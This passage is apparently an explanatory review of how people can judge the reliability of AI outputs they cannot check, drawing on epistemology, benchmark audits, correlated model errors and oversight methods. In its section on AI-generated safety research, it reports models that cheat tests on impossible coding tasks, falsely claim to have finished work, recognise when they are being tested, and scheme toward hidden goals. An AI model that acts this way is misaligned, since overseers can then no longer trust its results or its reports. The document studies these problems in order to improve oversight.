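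Y has to be more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. He might reach his view separately, or he might study X's reasons and look for objections X had not considered. Suppose two specialists each catch 80% of wrong proofs. If they miss errors independently, about one of the editor's 30 wrong proofs gets past both. If the second copies the first, six do.

For the same reason, Goldman argues that a small group of experts who think for themselves can be a better guide than a large group that follows a few leaders.

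### A gauge that checks itself

The overseer's position is worst when the source supplies the verdicts on its own outputs. Vogel's *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000) describes a driver, Roxanne, who trusts her petrol gauge although she has never checked it and knows nothing about its reliability. The gauge does work well. Whenever she looks at it, she forms a belief about what it reads and a belief about how much petrol is in the tank. Since these beliefs always match, she concludes each time that the gauge is right, and after many readings she infers that it is reliable.

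Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Roxanne has learned nothing about the gauge's accuracy, because a gauge stuck at "full" would have had the same perfect score. But process reliabilists struggle to explain her mistake. On their view, she knows how much petrol she has because she learned it from a reliable gauge. She can also see what the gauge reads, and the rest of her reasoning is ordinary deduction and induction.

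Stewart Cohen argued in *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002) that bootstrapping is a problem for any theory that lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know it is reliable. Requiring them to know this first would rule out bootstrapping. But then it is hard to see how anyone could start to learn that a source is reliable, since checking it means using another source, such as eyesight, which they would also have to know is reliable.

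Process reliabilism seems to allow that the editor could know that proofs are correct without having heard of the specialists' totals. If so, she could compile her own record. She would accept all 1,000 proofs, note each time that the system was right, and arrive at a score of 100%, although 30 of the proofs were wrong.

A reliabilist can reply that this method is not a reliable way to measure reliability, because it gives every source a perfect score. That seems right, whatever it means for the wider dispute. A test supports a source only to the extent that a worse source would probably have done worse on it.

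An AI system that grades itself can do a little better than Roxanne's gauge, because when it rereads a proof it may flag a step that went wrong by chance the first time. Suppose 10 of the editor's 30 wrong proofs contain random slips, while the other 20 come from a mistaken rule that the system applies every time. On rereading, it finds 8 of the slips and none of the other errors, and the record shows 99.2%. A close copy, such as the same model with different instructions, will tend to apply the same mistaken rule and so miss the errors that keep recurring.

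### Outcomes, tests and experts

The overseer therefore needs evidence of correctness that comes neither from the system nor from her own inspection of the output. This independent evidence can come from outcomes in the world, test results, later expert consensus and differently built AI models, listed roughly from strongest to weakest.

Outcomes are the strongest evidence because nobody's opinion decides them. An eclipse happens or it doesn't, however convincing the prediction was. Outcomes can still mislead when they have other causes. A patient may recover without the medicine, so in Goldman's account the layperson compares treated cases with untreated ones. Outcomes can also come too late to be useful. Someone who wants to know today whether there will be an eclipse in 2130 has to rely on the astronomer's record with earlier eclipses.

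Running tests is quicker. Whether a program passes doesn't depend on how good its code looks. But a test's quality depends on who wrote it, and in 2026 OpenAI found serious faults in two of the most widely used sets of tests.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real Python software projects. An AI model gets a problem's description and the existing code, and has to write a fix that passes tests the model can't see. Three software engineers independently reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each of these problems, and they found material flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

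Most of these flaws made the tests too strict. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular details that a correct fix didn't need. One test looked for a function named "get_annotation", which wasn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. In the terms used above, f was high, since correct programs failed.

OpenAI chose to audit problems that its model often failed, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole set. The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the 500. The choice of problems also affected which faults OpenAI could find. Failed problems reveal tests that reject correct programs, but tests that accept wrong programs would mostly be among the problems the models passed. Such an audit tends to make the systems look better than their scores, even if some of those scores are too high.

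There was evidence that models had been trained on some of the answers to SWE-bench Verified. Its problems come from public code that AI developers use for training, and every leading model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for at least some tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning included that parameter and the software version that introduced it. A score earned by recalling answers is a poor guide to how a model will do on problems whose answers were not in its training data. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs the test itself, now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

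In February, OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit of that set, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the set because some models copied solutions from the projects' revision histories instead of solving the tasks.

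Answer keys written by experts contain errors too. Reviews of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of advanced mathematics, have found errors in some of its problems.

Errors in the answer key matter more as systems improve. Suppose a system is right 97% of the time, the key is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. When exactly one of them is wrong, it is the key about 63% of the time. An overseer who counts every mismatch against the system will therefore underrate it. But if she rechecks only the mismatches, her corrections can only raise the system's score, and she will never find the cases where the system and the key make the same mistake. She should also recheck a random sample of the answers on which they agree.

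When no machine has checked a proof, the best available verdict on it is usually the settled opinion of experts who have had time to find mistakes. How reliable their agreement is depends on how they reached it. Huang shows this by simulating a community of scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and updates her estimate. Some handle the evidence better than others, and they can all see exactly how well each of them has predicted the tosses so far.

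In one version, the scientists rely only on their own evidence, while in the other they also adopt, to varying degrees, the opinions of those with the best records. The second community was less accurate, and its most trusted members were a worse guide to who was right. The scientists had converged too early on the opinions of a few people.

The result matters for the verdicts behind the track record. If the specialists consult the most respected among them before marking a proof, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent judgements, so they should mark the proofs before discussing them. The result doesn't undermine the editor's use of a record, since her system doesn't change its proofs in response to what she thinks of it.

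### Verdicts from other models

Specialists are scarce, so developers would like other AI models to supply the verdicts. Verdicts from AI models rank last because models often learn from similar data and may share errors. Two studies from 2026 tested what a differently built model can add when nobody has the right answers.

In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one model answer a question and a second model read the answer. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, so the second model doesn't have to write anything. If it gives low probabilities to the words the first model wrote, the two disagree, and the answer gets a high "surprise" score.

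To test how well the score picked out wrong answers, they measured the chance that a wrong answer scored higher than a correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the average was 0.73 for the score and 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. A model's own uncertainty doesn't help when the model is confidently wrong, which is the case that most concerns an overseer. On school mathematics problems, the score's advantage was smaller (0.62 against 0.58).

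On MMLU, a second model of about the same size from a different developer often worked as well as a much stronger one. Gorbett and Jana suggest that models with different training make different confident mistakes. The method fails when both models lack the same knowledge. It scored 0.42, worse than guessing, for one pair with almost equal accuracy on a trivia test. Asking the second model directly whether the answer was right did little better than chance on most of the tests.

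Suppose disagreement worked as well on the editor's proofs as it did on MMLU, and that the scores of correct and wrong proofs follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that flagged 10% of the correct proofs would also flag about 34% of the wrong ones. If she rejected everything flagged, she would lose 97 correct proofs to avoid 10 wrong ones. But sending the 107 flagged proofs to a specialist would make sense, because they would contain 10 errors, compared with about 3 in a random 107. The specialist's verdicts could not serve as the system's track record, though, because the flagged proofs are not a random sample.

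The method may not work this well for her. Gorbett and Jana tested only small models on short questions with known answers, and the second model was always at least as accurate as the first. Someone overseeing a leading system may have only weaker models to check it with.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tried to use weaker models with a method called peer prediction, which economists developed for rewarding honest answers that nobody can verify. The idea is that a better-informed person can predict a less informed one, but not the other way round. In slides for a talk on the method, Qiu and colleagues illustrate it with a puzzle. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around a circle of radius 3. How many turns does it make? The tempting answer is 3, but the correct one is 4. Someone who knows this can guess that most people will say 3, while those who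 say 3 won't expect anyone to say 4. (The puzzle appeared in a 1982 American college admissions test, and the person who set it had the wrong answer.)

In the version for AI, several models answer the same question, and a separate model, which may be much weaker, tries to predict one model's answer with and without having read another's. The model whose answer it read gets the score

log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer).

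If reading an answer raises the probability from 20% to 60%, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. If it lowers the probability from 20% to 10%, the score is about −0.7. Qiu and colleagues prove that when all the models start from the same expectations, none can expect to gain by answering dishonestly as long as the others are honest. This is still approximately true when their expectations differ, if the group is large and diverse enough.

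To test peer prediction, researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then retrained it to prefer answers that scored highly under peer prediction. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the model making the predictions was about 60 times smaller. Asking a model to judge answers directly worked much less well. Such a judge did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

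However, honest answers can be wrong. If all the models make the same mistake, an answer containing it will help predict the others and score well. In one experiment with four models, the method also rewarded deceptive models once they made up half the group, though it was more reliable with a smaller predicting model. Average scores rose with accuracy in mathematics (a correlation of 0.80), but in general knowledge they fell as accuracy rose (−0.56).

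For individual answers, the scores correlated only weakly with correctness. The best correlation was 0.19, and the correlation was negative when the largest model made the predictions. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations tend to be low when one variable has only two values, here right and wrong, and even a direct judge of the largest size reached only 0.24. More importantly for the editor, the scores are relative. They can indicate that one system is better than another, but not whether the better one is right 97% of the time or 67%. For that, she still needs someone to check a random sample of its proofs.

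## When does a good record on checkable tasks support trust in uncheckable ones?

A random sample shows the editor how often the system is right about proofs like those in the sample, but the proof on her desk may be of another sort. Suppose that 950 of her 1,000 proofs dealt with routine questions and 50 with hard ones, and that most of the errors were in the hard ones:

| Proofs | Number | Wrong | Correct |
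|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 950 | 10 | 98.9% |
| Hard | 50 | 20 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 30 | 97% |

The overall accuracy is still 97%, but only 60% of the hard proofs are correct. Specialists can check routine proofs fairly easily, so the editor needs the system most for the hard ones, where the 97% figure overstates the system's accuracy. If half the proofs she asks for are hard, about 79% of those she receives will be correct.

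### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases used as a guide to a new one. The reference class problem is that a new case fits many such sets, and the system's accuracy may differ for each. The editor's new proof, for example, may be long, concern number theory, prove a hard theorem and come from the latest version of the system.

The narrowest class ignores the fewest facts about the new case, but it also contains the fewest cases, so its error rate is harder to estimate. The 50 hard proofs show only that the error rate on hard proofs is probably between about 26% and 55%. If four of them come from the same branch of mathematics as the new proof, and all four are correct, the error rate for that branch could still be as high as 53%.

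The problem is worse when difficulty also determines which outputs people can check. If the specialists could follow only the 950 routine proofs, the editor would record 98.9% accuracy whether the system had got all 50 hard proofs right or none of them.

Published figures often mix classes too. *From Solvers to Research*, a 2026 survey, describes a project in which an AI system and then human experts went through 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's problems. The project counted 13 as addressed, but for eight of them it had only found an existing solution in the literature. According to the survey, 13 out of 700 is therefore not a success rate for finding proofs, and some of the 700 were not really open. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) avoids this by fixing the class in advance. It reports a 3% success rate on 68 open Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 per problem and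 formal verification of every solution. Readers know which problems this figure covers, but it measures how often a system finds proofs, and the editor wants to know how often its claimed proofs are right.

### Why success may not carry over

Two tasks can look like easy and hard versions of the same thing but test different abilities. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges who had all competed at or near the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad marked more than 5,000 AI-written proofs. For some of the problems, anyone with an answer key could check the final answer, but only an expert could check the proof. Three leading models of the time scored about equally well on final answers. When the judges also required a valid proof, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by only 8%, while that of OpenAI's o3 fell by almost 30%, to 59.5%. Someone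 with only the answer key could not have known which model to trust with a proof. Only 114 of more than 1,700 wrong solutions included an admission that the model could not solve the problem.

What a model gains from training can depend even on how a problem is written. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on short planning problems usually helped models with longer problems written in the same form. When the same procedure appeared in a different form, the benefit was close to zero or negative.

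A system's record on checkable tasks may also overstate how well it does on other tasks because of how it was trained. Developers can most easily reward a system on tasks that a computer can mark, so it has often been trained most on those.

A system may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that even a file name can reveal to a system that it is being tested.

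### Errors that come together

If nobody can check an answer, an overseer might ask several systems and see whether they agree. Agreement is less useful the more often the systems make the same mistakes. Copies of one model share any false rule it has learned, and different models also make some of the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set, where chance would give 13%, and 60% of the time on the second, where chance would give 33%. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when those came from different companies. The overlap may therefore grow as models improve, which would make it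 less true that models with different training make different confident mistakes, as Gorbett and Jana had suggested they do.

Suppose two systems each get 60% of hard questions right, and each question has four possible answers. If they go wrong independently and pick wrong answers at random, an answer they agree on is correct about seven times in eight. Now suppose they tend to fail on the same questions, so that both are right on 50% and both wrong on 30%. If they then share a wrong answer 60% of the time, the chance that an agreed answer is correct is

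0.50 / (0.50 + 0.30 × 0.60) ≈ 74%.

The overlap can be larger than that. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. With that figure, the chance in the example falls to 66%, hardly better than trusting one system. A majority vote of 15 models on the Colombian questions was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

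Some pairs of models share far fewer errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) took the cases in which at least one of two models was wrong and measured how often both gave the same wrong answer. The figure ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% among four pairs chosen as illustrations. An overseer could look for a pair that rarely shares errors, but she needs questions with known answers to find one, and the pair might share more errors on the questions she can't check. The models' confidence may not help her spot shared errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), models from OpenAI and Anthropic were usually confident in the wrong answers they shared, though the samples were very small.

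Shared errors also distort the marks models give each other. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer correct when it makes the same mistake. In Dekoninck's study, o3 judged 77% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 85% to 88% of other models' proofs. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes another weakness in proof grading, in which AI graders identified a fatal flaw in a proof and still gave it generous partial credit.

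### AI-generated safety research

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute apply these worries to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents gathers evidence on whether the next is safe. The plan ends with an estimate of the probability that the new agents are not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal).

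Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming either, and argue that the estimate could still be badly wrong. Some of the work involves what they call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and which humans judge in systematically flawed ways. One such task is deciding how much an experiment on a weak model shows about a stronger one. People also make errors in this work that go undetected, but Bowkis and colleagues give four main reasons to expect errors to be harder to find when AI agents do it.

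Bowkis and colleagues argue that training for human approval concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They infer this from how the training works. Some evidence for it comes from work by Wen and colleagues on models that became more convincing to people without becoming more accurate, cited by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*.

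Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make, so reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a test of scheming "scheming_test.py", which would reveal its purpose to the model being tested. This is a plausible illustration, but nobody has yet compared how often reviewers catch such mistakes with how often they catch familiar ones.

The third reason is a prediction that safety research on very capable systems may depend on arguments people cannot follow. The mathematician who found one of OpenAI's October manuscripts unintelligible had a mild version of this problem, but he may have struggled with the writing rather than the argument.

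Finally, agents share weights, training data and training methods, so their errors are likely to be more correlated than those of human researchers. Here the evidence is better. Besides their own results, Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett, who found that on creative tasks language models' responses resemble one another much more than people's do. Research judgements could be different, of course. (The introduction to the Bowkis paper adds a fifth reason, that a safety estimate may draw on far more research when agents produce it, which leaves more room for correlations that are hard to spot.)

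A system can be honest and accurate on tasks within its abilities and still cheat or falsely claim success on tasks beyond them, which is a risk for an overseer who has only a record of easy tasks. In figures given by Bowkis and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. The figures don't show that such errors escape notice, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many are still relatively easy to catch.

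Correct research can also mislead if someone combines it badly. Suppose ten papers each support the claim that a new system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten are wrong would be one in ten billion. But if all ten depend on one theory of how such systems behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%.

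Other sciences have recovered from long-lived errors because later work exposed them. Nineteenth-century physicists believed in an ether that carried light, and experiments eventually led them to give it up. Safety researchers may not get that chance, since people might deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake. The editor has more room for error because she can retract a proof.

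Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can judge and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones, or they could break a hard task into parts that people can judge. With the first approach, nobody can measure whether the skill carried over if nobody can score the hard task. With the second, some parts will still need judgement, and existing methods don't show how to recombine uncertain and correlated parts.

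They suggest practising on tasks with known answers. Researchers could use tasks that experts find easy to judge and laypeople find hard, or ask agents to redo research that was finished after the agents' training data ended. They could also have one team hide errors in a collection of papers and count how many a second team finds with AI help. These experiments would replace much of the argument with evidence, but only for tasks that somebody can mark.

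### From easy tasks to hard ones

Researchers have tested whether training on easy or checkable tasks improves performance on hard ones. These experiments measure how far skills transfer, which is slightly different from whether doing well on easy tasks predicts doing well on hard ones. But if skills transferred evenly, a record on easy tasks would be a much better guide to performance on hard ones.

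Hase and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on easy examples often did about as well on hard problems as models trained on hard ones, and Sun and colleagues (2024) found that training only on easy tasks could beat training on everything. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) dispute these encouraging results in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They sorted the questions in each of six standard tests into ten levels of difficulty, trained seven small models on one level at a time, and tested them on the other nine. Most of the improvement was at levels close to the one used in training. The improvement shrank as the gap in difficulty widened, and some models ended up worse than before training. On one broad knowledge test, a model trained on the easiest tenth did well on the next few levels, but its performance fell quickly on the harder half.

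Kordi and colleagues measured difficulty by how well thousands of language models did on each question, while most earlier studies relied on human ideas of difficulty. The two measures barely match. For example, the number of reasoning steps in a solution had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another. So if the editor sorts proofs by what mathematicians find hard, she may put a proof that is hard for the system in the routine pile.

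The training method matters too. In *MetaLint* (2025), simple fine-tuning on easy rules of good programming practice made one model worse at detecting violations of hard rules and another slightly better.

Another approach uses no human answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for a logically consistent set of true-or-false labels that the model can predict from one another. The idea is that the model already has the relevant concept and only needs prompting to use it. Training on these labels worked as well as training on correct ones in two tests, and better than training on crowdsourced labels in a third.

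Canavan and colleagues doubted that this success would hold on messier data, where something other than truth may stand out more to the model. They took school mathematics problems with one right and one wrong solution, and added a remark that some character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. Most methods, including one trained on easy tasks, lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the researchers added extra punctuation instead, most lost less than five. When they tested the methods on the factual accuracy of political statements, nearly all the methods' results matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their truth.

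One of their results favours training on easy tasks. They trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity, using only statements about which of two numbers is larger, and then used it to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones. With a large model it scored 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Methods that learned from unlabelled commands, of which 99% or 100% were safe, scored 0.75 at best. But with a smaller model the same classifier scored only 0.67. Someone without labelled commands could not have known which of these scores the classifier had got, and Canavan and colleagues warn that such a method may fail unnoticed until it does serious damage.

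### Knowledge without verification

People seem to know some things they cannot verify, so it would be too strong to conclude that nobody can know anything in a domain where checking is impossible. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives three examples in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research group Forethought: stars that have moved beyond the visible universe still exist; the universe is billions of years old and did not appear five minutes ago looking old; and no leprechaun appeared in the author's bedroom two minutes ago, made soup and vanished.

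Bentham's Bulldog thinks people have philosophical knowledge even though evolution never selected for it. Evolution selected for reproduction, and a general ability to reason developed because it helped people reproduce. If that ability led people to truths they could not check, AI systems that are good at reasoning in general might reach such truths too. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

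The post describes a plan by Carl Shulman that resembles the editor's problem. Developers would build several very capable AIs with different methods of reasoning, for example with more or less weight on intuition or simplicity. They would see which did best on questions with checkable answers, then trust its answers to the rest. In a second plan, philosophers would grade AIs that are somewhat better than they are, those AIs would grade still better ones, and so on. Bentham's Bulldog admits that either plan could fail. The best way to reason about checkable questions may not be the best way to reason about others, and a system that starts from bad moral intuitions might only become more consistent in its mistakes.

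Responding to Shulman's plan, one commenter on Forethought's site argued that people don't have to extrapolate blindly from the checkable cases, because they can look for relevant differences between the two domains, adjust for them, and ask whether an AI's rules of reasoning are plausible in their own right. Another commenter questioned the second plan's assumption that people can recognize better philosophy than they can produce.

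The best objection concerns the stars. The commenter argued that people are confident the stars still exist because a great deal of evidence supports a theory of physics in which the edge of the visible universe only limits what light can reach us, and nothing in that theory would make a star vanish on crossing it. This knowledge therefore rests on a tested explanation that covers both sides of the edge, rather than on success in checkable cases simply carrying over. The objection doesn't refute the example, but it makes the analogy to AI harder to support, because nobody has a comparable theory of why an AI system that is good at science would be good at ethics.

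Some questions may have no correct answer. In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, describes much of philosophy as extending concepts to unfamiliar cases, such as whether using pigs in medical experiments is morally acceptable. He finds it plausible that some of these extensions have no objectively correct answer, even though people care about the outcome. A figure like 97% would then have no clear meaning. The editor doesn't have this problem, since a hard proof is valid or invalid whether or not anyone can tell.

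### What would justify the step

The most direct evidence comes from checking a random sample of the hard outputs. A random 100 of the editor's 1,000 proofs would include only about five hard ones, so the specialists should sample the easy and hard proofs separately and spend most of their time on the hard ones. If they checked 30 hard proofs and found no errors, the usual upper bound on the error rate for hard proofs would be about 10%.

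They should draw the sample before anyone knows which proofs will be easy to check, and keep in the count any they cannot settle. Suppose that of 30 hard proofs they find 24 correct and two wrong, and give up on four. The system's accuracy on the sample is then between 80% and 93%. Dropping the four would give 92%, close to the top of that range. Proofs can easily go unsettled in practice. Dekoninck's judges, for example, could decline to grade a proof they found too convoluted.

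A paper listed as solving an open problem may also turn out later to contain an error, as *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) notes. The specialists will therefore have better verdicts if they return to the same sample after a year or two, when other mathematicians have tried to use the results. The editor can rely on those verdicts for new proofs only if the system and the kind of question have stayed much the same.

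If nobody can check even a sample of the system's answers to hard questions, a user needs an explanation of its success on easier ones that also applies to the hard ones. Suppose the system releases a proof only after a formal proof checker has accepted it. This explains its success with routine proofs, and every step of a hard proof has to pass the same test. (The formal statement could still misstate the question, and that may well be more likely when the question is hard.) If the system instead does well on routine proofs because its training data contained many similar ones, that is a reason to expect it to do worse on hard ones.

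An explanation earns trust by making predictions that could fail. The difficulty scale used by Kordi and colleagues offers a simple example. For a system of ability a and a question of difficulty d, it gives

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d))).

If the routine proofs are all equally difficult, and the hard ones are too, then by the editor's figures the hard proofs are about 4.1 units above the routine ones on the difficulty scale. A new system that got 99.9% of routine proofs right should then get about 94% of hard ones right. Kordi and colleagues found some support for this kind of prediction, since a family of models not used to set the scale also did worse at each higher level of difficulty. But building the scale required people to mark hard answers. To predict accuracy on questions harder than any that people have marked, the editor could test how well the formula predicts accuracy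 on hard proofs from accuracy on routine ones, then extend it by a step of about the same size. The further she extends it beyond that, the less her past successes support the prediction.

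## Is a source that is almost always right a source of knowledge?

Suppose the editor has good evidence that, for proofs like the one on her desk, the system is right 97% of the time. She believes this proof is correct, and it is. Does she know that it is correct?

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that she does not, if all she has to go on is that the proof came from the system. He grants that generative AI, which produces text, images and other material after training on huge amounts of data, is usually right. His argument has three premises:

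1. A person knows something only if her belief is safe, meaning that it could not easily have been false.
2. A source can be right nearly every time and still be one that could easily have gone wrong.
3. Generative AI is such a source, because it is indifferent to whether its outputs are true.

He concludes that merely trusting generative AI is not a way to gain knowledge, but that people can gain knowledge with its help "so long as one combines it with independent epistemic support". The support he describes is checking the output for errors. The editor cannot do this, so she needs some other kind of support, unless one of the premises is false.

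### Parachutes and lottery tickets

Pritchard illustrates the second premise with a parachute that opens on 99% of jumps but nearly fails on every one because of a design flaw. He thinks nobody should trust it, because it could easily stay shut. He adds that skydivers carry a reserve chute so that they could not easily end up without an open parachute, rather than because main parachutes often fail.

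This example doesn't separate safety from reliability very well. A 1% chance of death is reason enough not to jump, and someone who used this parachute every week would probably die within 69 weeks. A reserve that also opens 99% of the time, independently of the main chute, cuts the risk to one in 10,000. A person who cared only about probabilities would therefore refuse the faulty parachute and pack the reserve.

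In an example from Pritchard, a woman holds one ticket in a national lottery. The draw has taken place, but she hasn't heard the result. She concludes from the odds that her ticket lost, and she is right. Smith reports in *Four Arguments for Denying that Lottery Beliefs are Justified* that philosophers widely agree such a person doesn't know she has lost, and other people seem to agree. Pritchard says she would know if she read the winning number in a respected newspaper.

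A case in Smith's *What Else Justification Could Be* suggests that the newspaper does more than make her more certain. Bob has a ticket in a community lottery with 100 tickets and another in a national lottery with a million. He hears an announcer read out the winning number in the community lottery, and it isn't his. He hasn't heard the national result. Most people would say he knows that he lost the community lottery but not that he lost the national one.

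Yet the announcer might have misread the number. If announcers misread one draw in 1,000, the chance that Bob won the community lottery but heard the wrong number is 1/100 × 1/1,000, or one in 100,000. His chance of having won the national lottery is one in a million. He is therefore ten times as likely to be wrong about the community lottery, even though that is the one whose result he seems to know. So knowledge must require more than a high probability of being right.

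On Pritchard's account, the woman who goes by the odds could easily have been wrong, because only a few balls would have had to fall differently. The newspaper reader could not easily have been wrong, because a respected paper takes great care to print the right numbers. She relies on the paper to check the result. If Pritchard is right about her, a person can gain knowledge from a source whose outputs she doesn't check. The editor then has to ask whether her system is more like the newspaper or the odds.

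### Does indifference to truth make errors easy?

Pritchard bases his third premise on hallucinations, in which an AI system presents invented material as fact and may cite sources that do not exist. When a user points out the error, the system usually retracts it at once. Pritchard thinks that a hallucinating system is neither trying to be accurate, as a mistaken expert is, nor trying to mislead, as a liar is. He calls this "epistemic indifference", a term he borrows from Johan Fredrikzon.

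But a source can be indifferent to truth without easily going wrong, as thermometers and proof checkers show. Pritchard himself says that generative AI is in some respects more like a thermometer than a liar. An indifferent system won't avoid errors out of honesty, but something else may prevent them, depending on how the system works and what happens to its outputs before anyone relies on them.

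Safety also depends on the task. Pritchard gives no error rates and treats generative AI as a single source. A system might invent references to an obscure author and still have almost no chance of getting 7 × 8 wrong, so its errors about references needn't make a belief about the product unsafe. Similarly, if a developer releases only proofs that a formal checker has accepted, the system can hallucinate in its drafts without sending the editor an invalid proof. In the editor's actual case, the best reason to think she could easily be wrong is that specialists found errors in 30 proofs of the same kind.

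Pritchard also draws evidence from images, since an AI system may describe one picture correctly and another wrongly although the two look identical to a person. He cites Su and colleagues (2019), who changed a system's classification of an image by altering a single pixel. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, cites the same work but argues that safety does not require a system to withstand such attacks. A convincing liar or a mule disguised as a zebra can trick people too, but they still know many things in situations where nobody is trying to trick them. On this view, attacks threaten knowledge only if the system is operating where they are sufficiently likely.

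### How close must a possible error be?

Vandenburgh agrees with Pritchard that knowledge requires safety. He suggests measuring how close a possible error is by its probability given the system's output, and counting it as close if that probability is above some threshold. In his example, a system detects Covid well but mistakes SARS for it. Suppose that among every 1,000 patients it labels as having Covid, one has SARS at one hospital and 200 have SARS at a second. At the second hospital, even a correct diagnosis is unsafe, because the patient could easily have been one of those with SARS.

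By this measure, a source becomes safe when it is accurate enough where people use it. Vandenburgh doesn't say where the threshold lies, so it isn't clear whether 3% is too much. The lottery is also a problem, because a one-in-a-million chance of winning would presumably fall below any sensible threshold. If probability alone made an error close, the ticket holder's belief would be safe after all.

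Pritchard instead asks how little would have to change for the person to be wrong. This test explains why the ticket holder lacks knowledge, but it may be too strict for AI. A system that chooses its words partly at random may be only one unlucky choice away from a flawed proof, even if it makes such a choice only once in a billion proofs. Under this test, the editor might never gain knowledge by trusting such a system, however rare its errors.

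The same reasoning might count against the newspaper, since a misprint can begin with one slip of a finger. Someone will probably catch the slip before the paper goes to press, so several people would have to fail at once for it to be printed. But AI developers can add checks as well. Pritchard allows that future AI might be safe enough to trust. By his reasoning, today's systems might be safe enough on tasks where checks stop most of their errors.

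### Human experts and instruments

Human experts make mistakes too, so one worry about Pritchard's argument is that it implies people can't learn anything from experts. Suppose 3% of the proofs a referee approves turn out to be wrong. An editor who trusts her could be wrong just as easily as one who trusts the AI system. The referee's sincerity doesn't help, because the safety condition doesn't depend on motives.

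Pritchard says that experts' errors are very different from hallucinations, and one difference that might matter is predictability. He describes AI systems as going wrong "in surprising ways", whereas people often know when an expert is more likely to err, such as when she is tired, in a hurry or outside her field. An editor who knows that none of this applies to a referee may have better grounds for trust than the referee's overall record suggests. Likewise, a thermometer with a fresh battery may be a source of knowledge even if thermometers often fail because of flat batteries.

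Vandenburgh doubts that the strangeness of an error matters in itself. He points out that mistaking a façade for a barn would also seem strange if we considered only what each is made of. He thinks the likelihood of encountering the error matters instead. If he is right, an AI system and a human referee with the same error rate in the same setting are equally good sources.

### Errors that call for an explanation

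Smith distinguishes the newspaper from the odds in another way. In his main example, a computer picks one of a million values at random, and its background will be blue for 999,999 of them and red for the other. The computer's owner switches it on and leaves the room. Because blue is so likely, he believes that the background is blue. Bruce, who knows nothing about the random process, walks in and sees a blue background.

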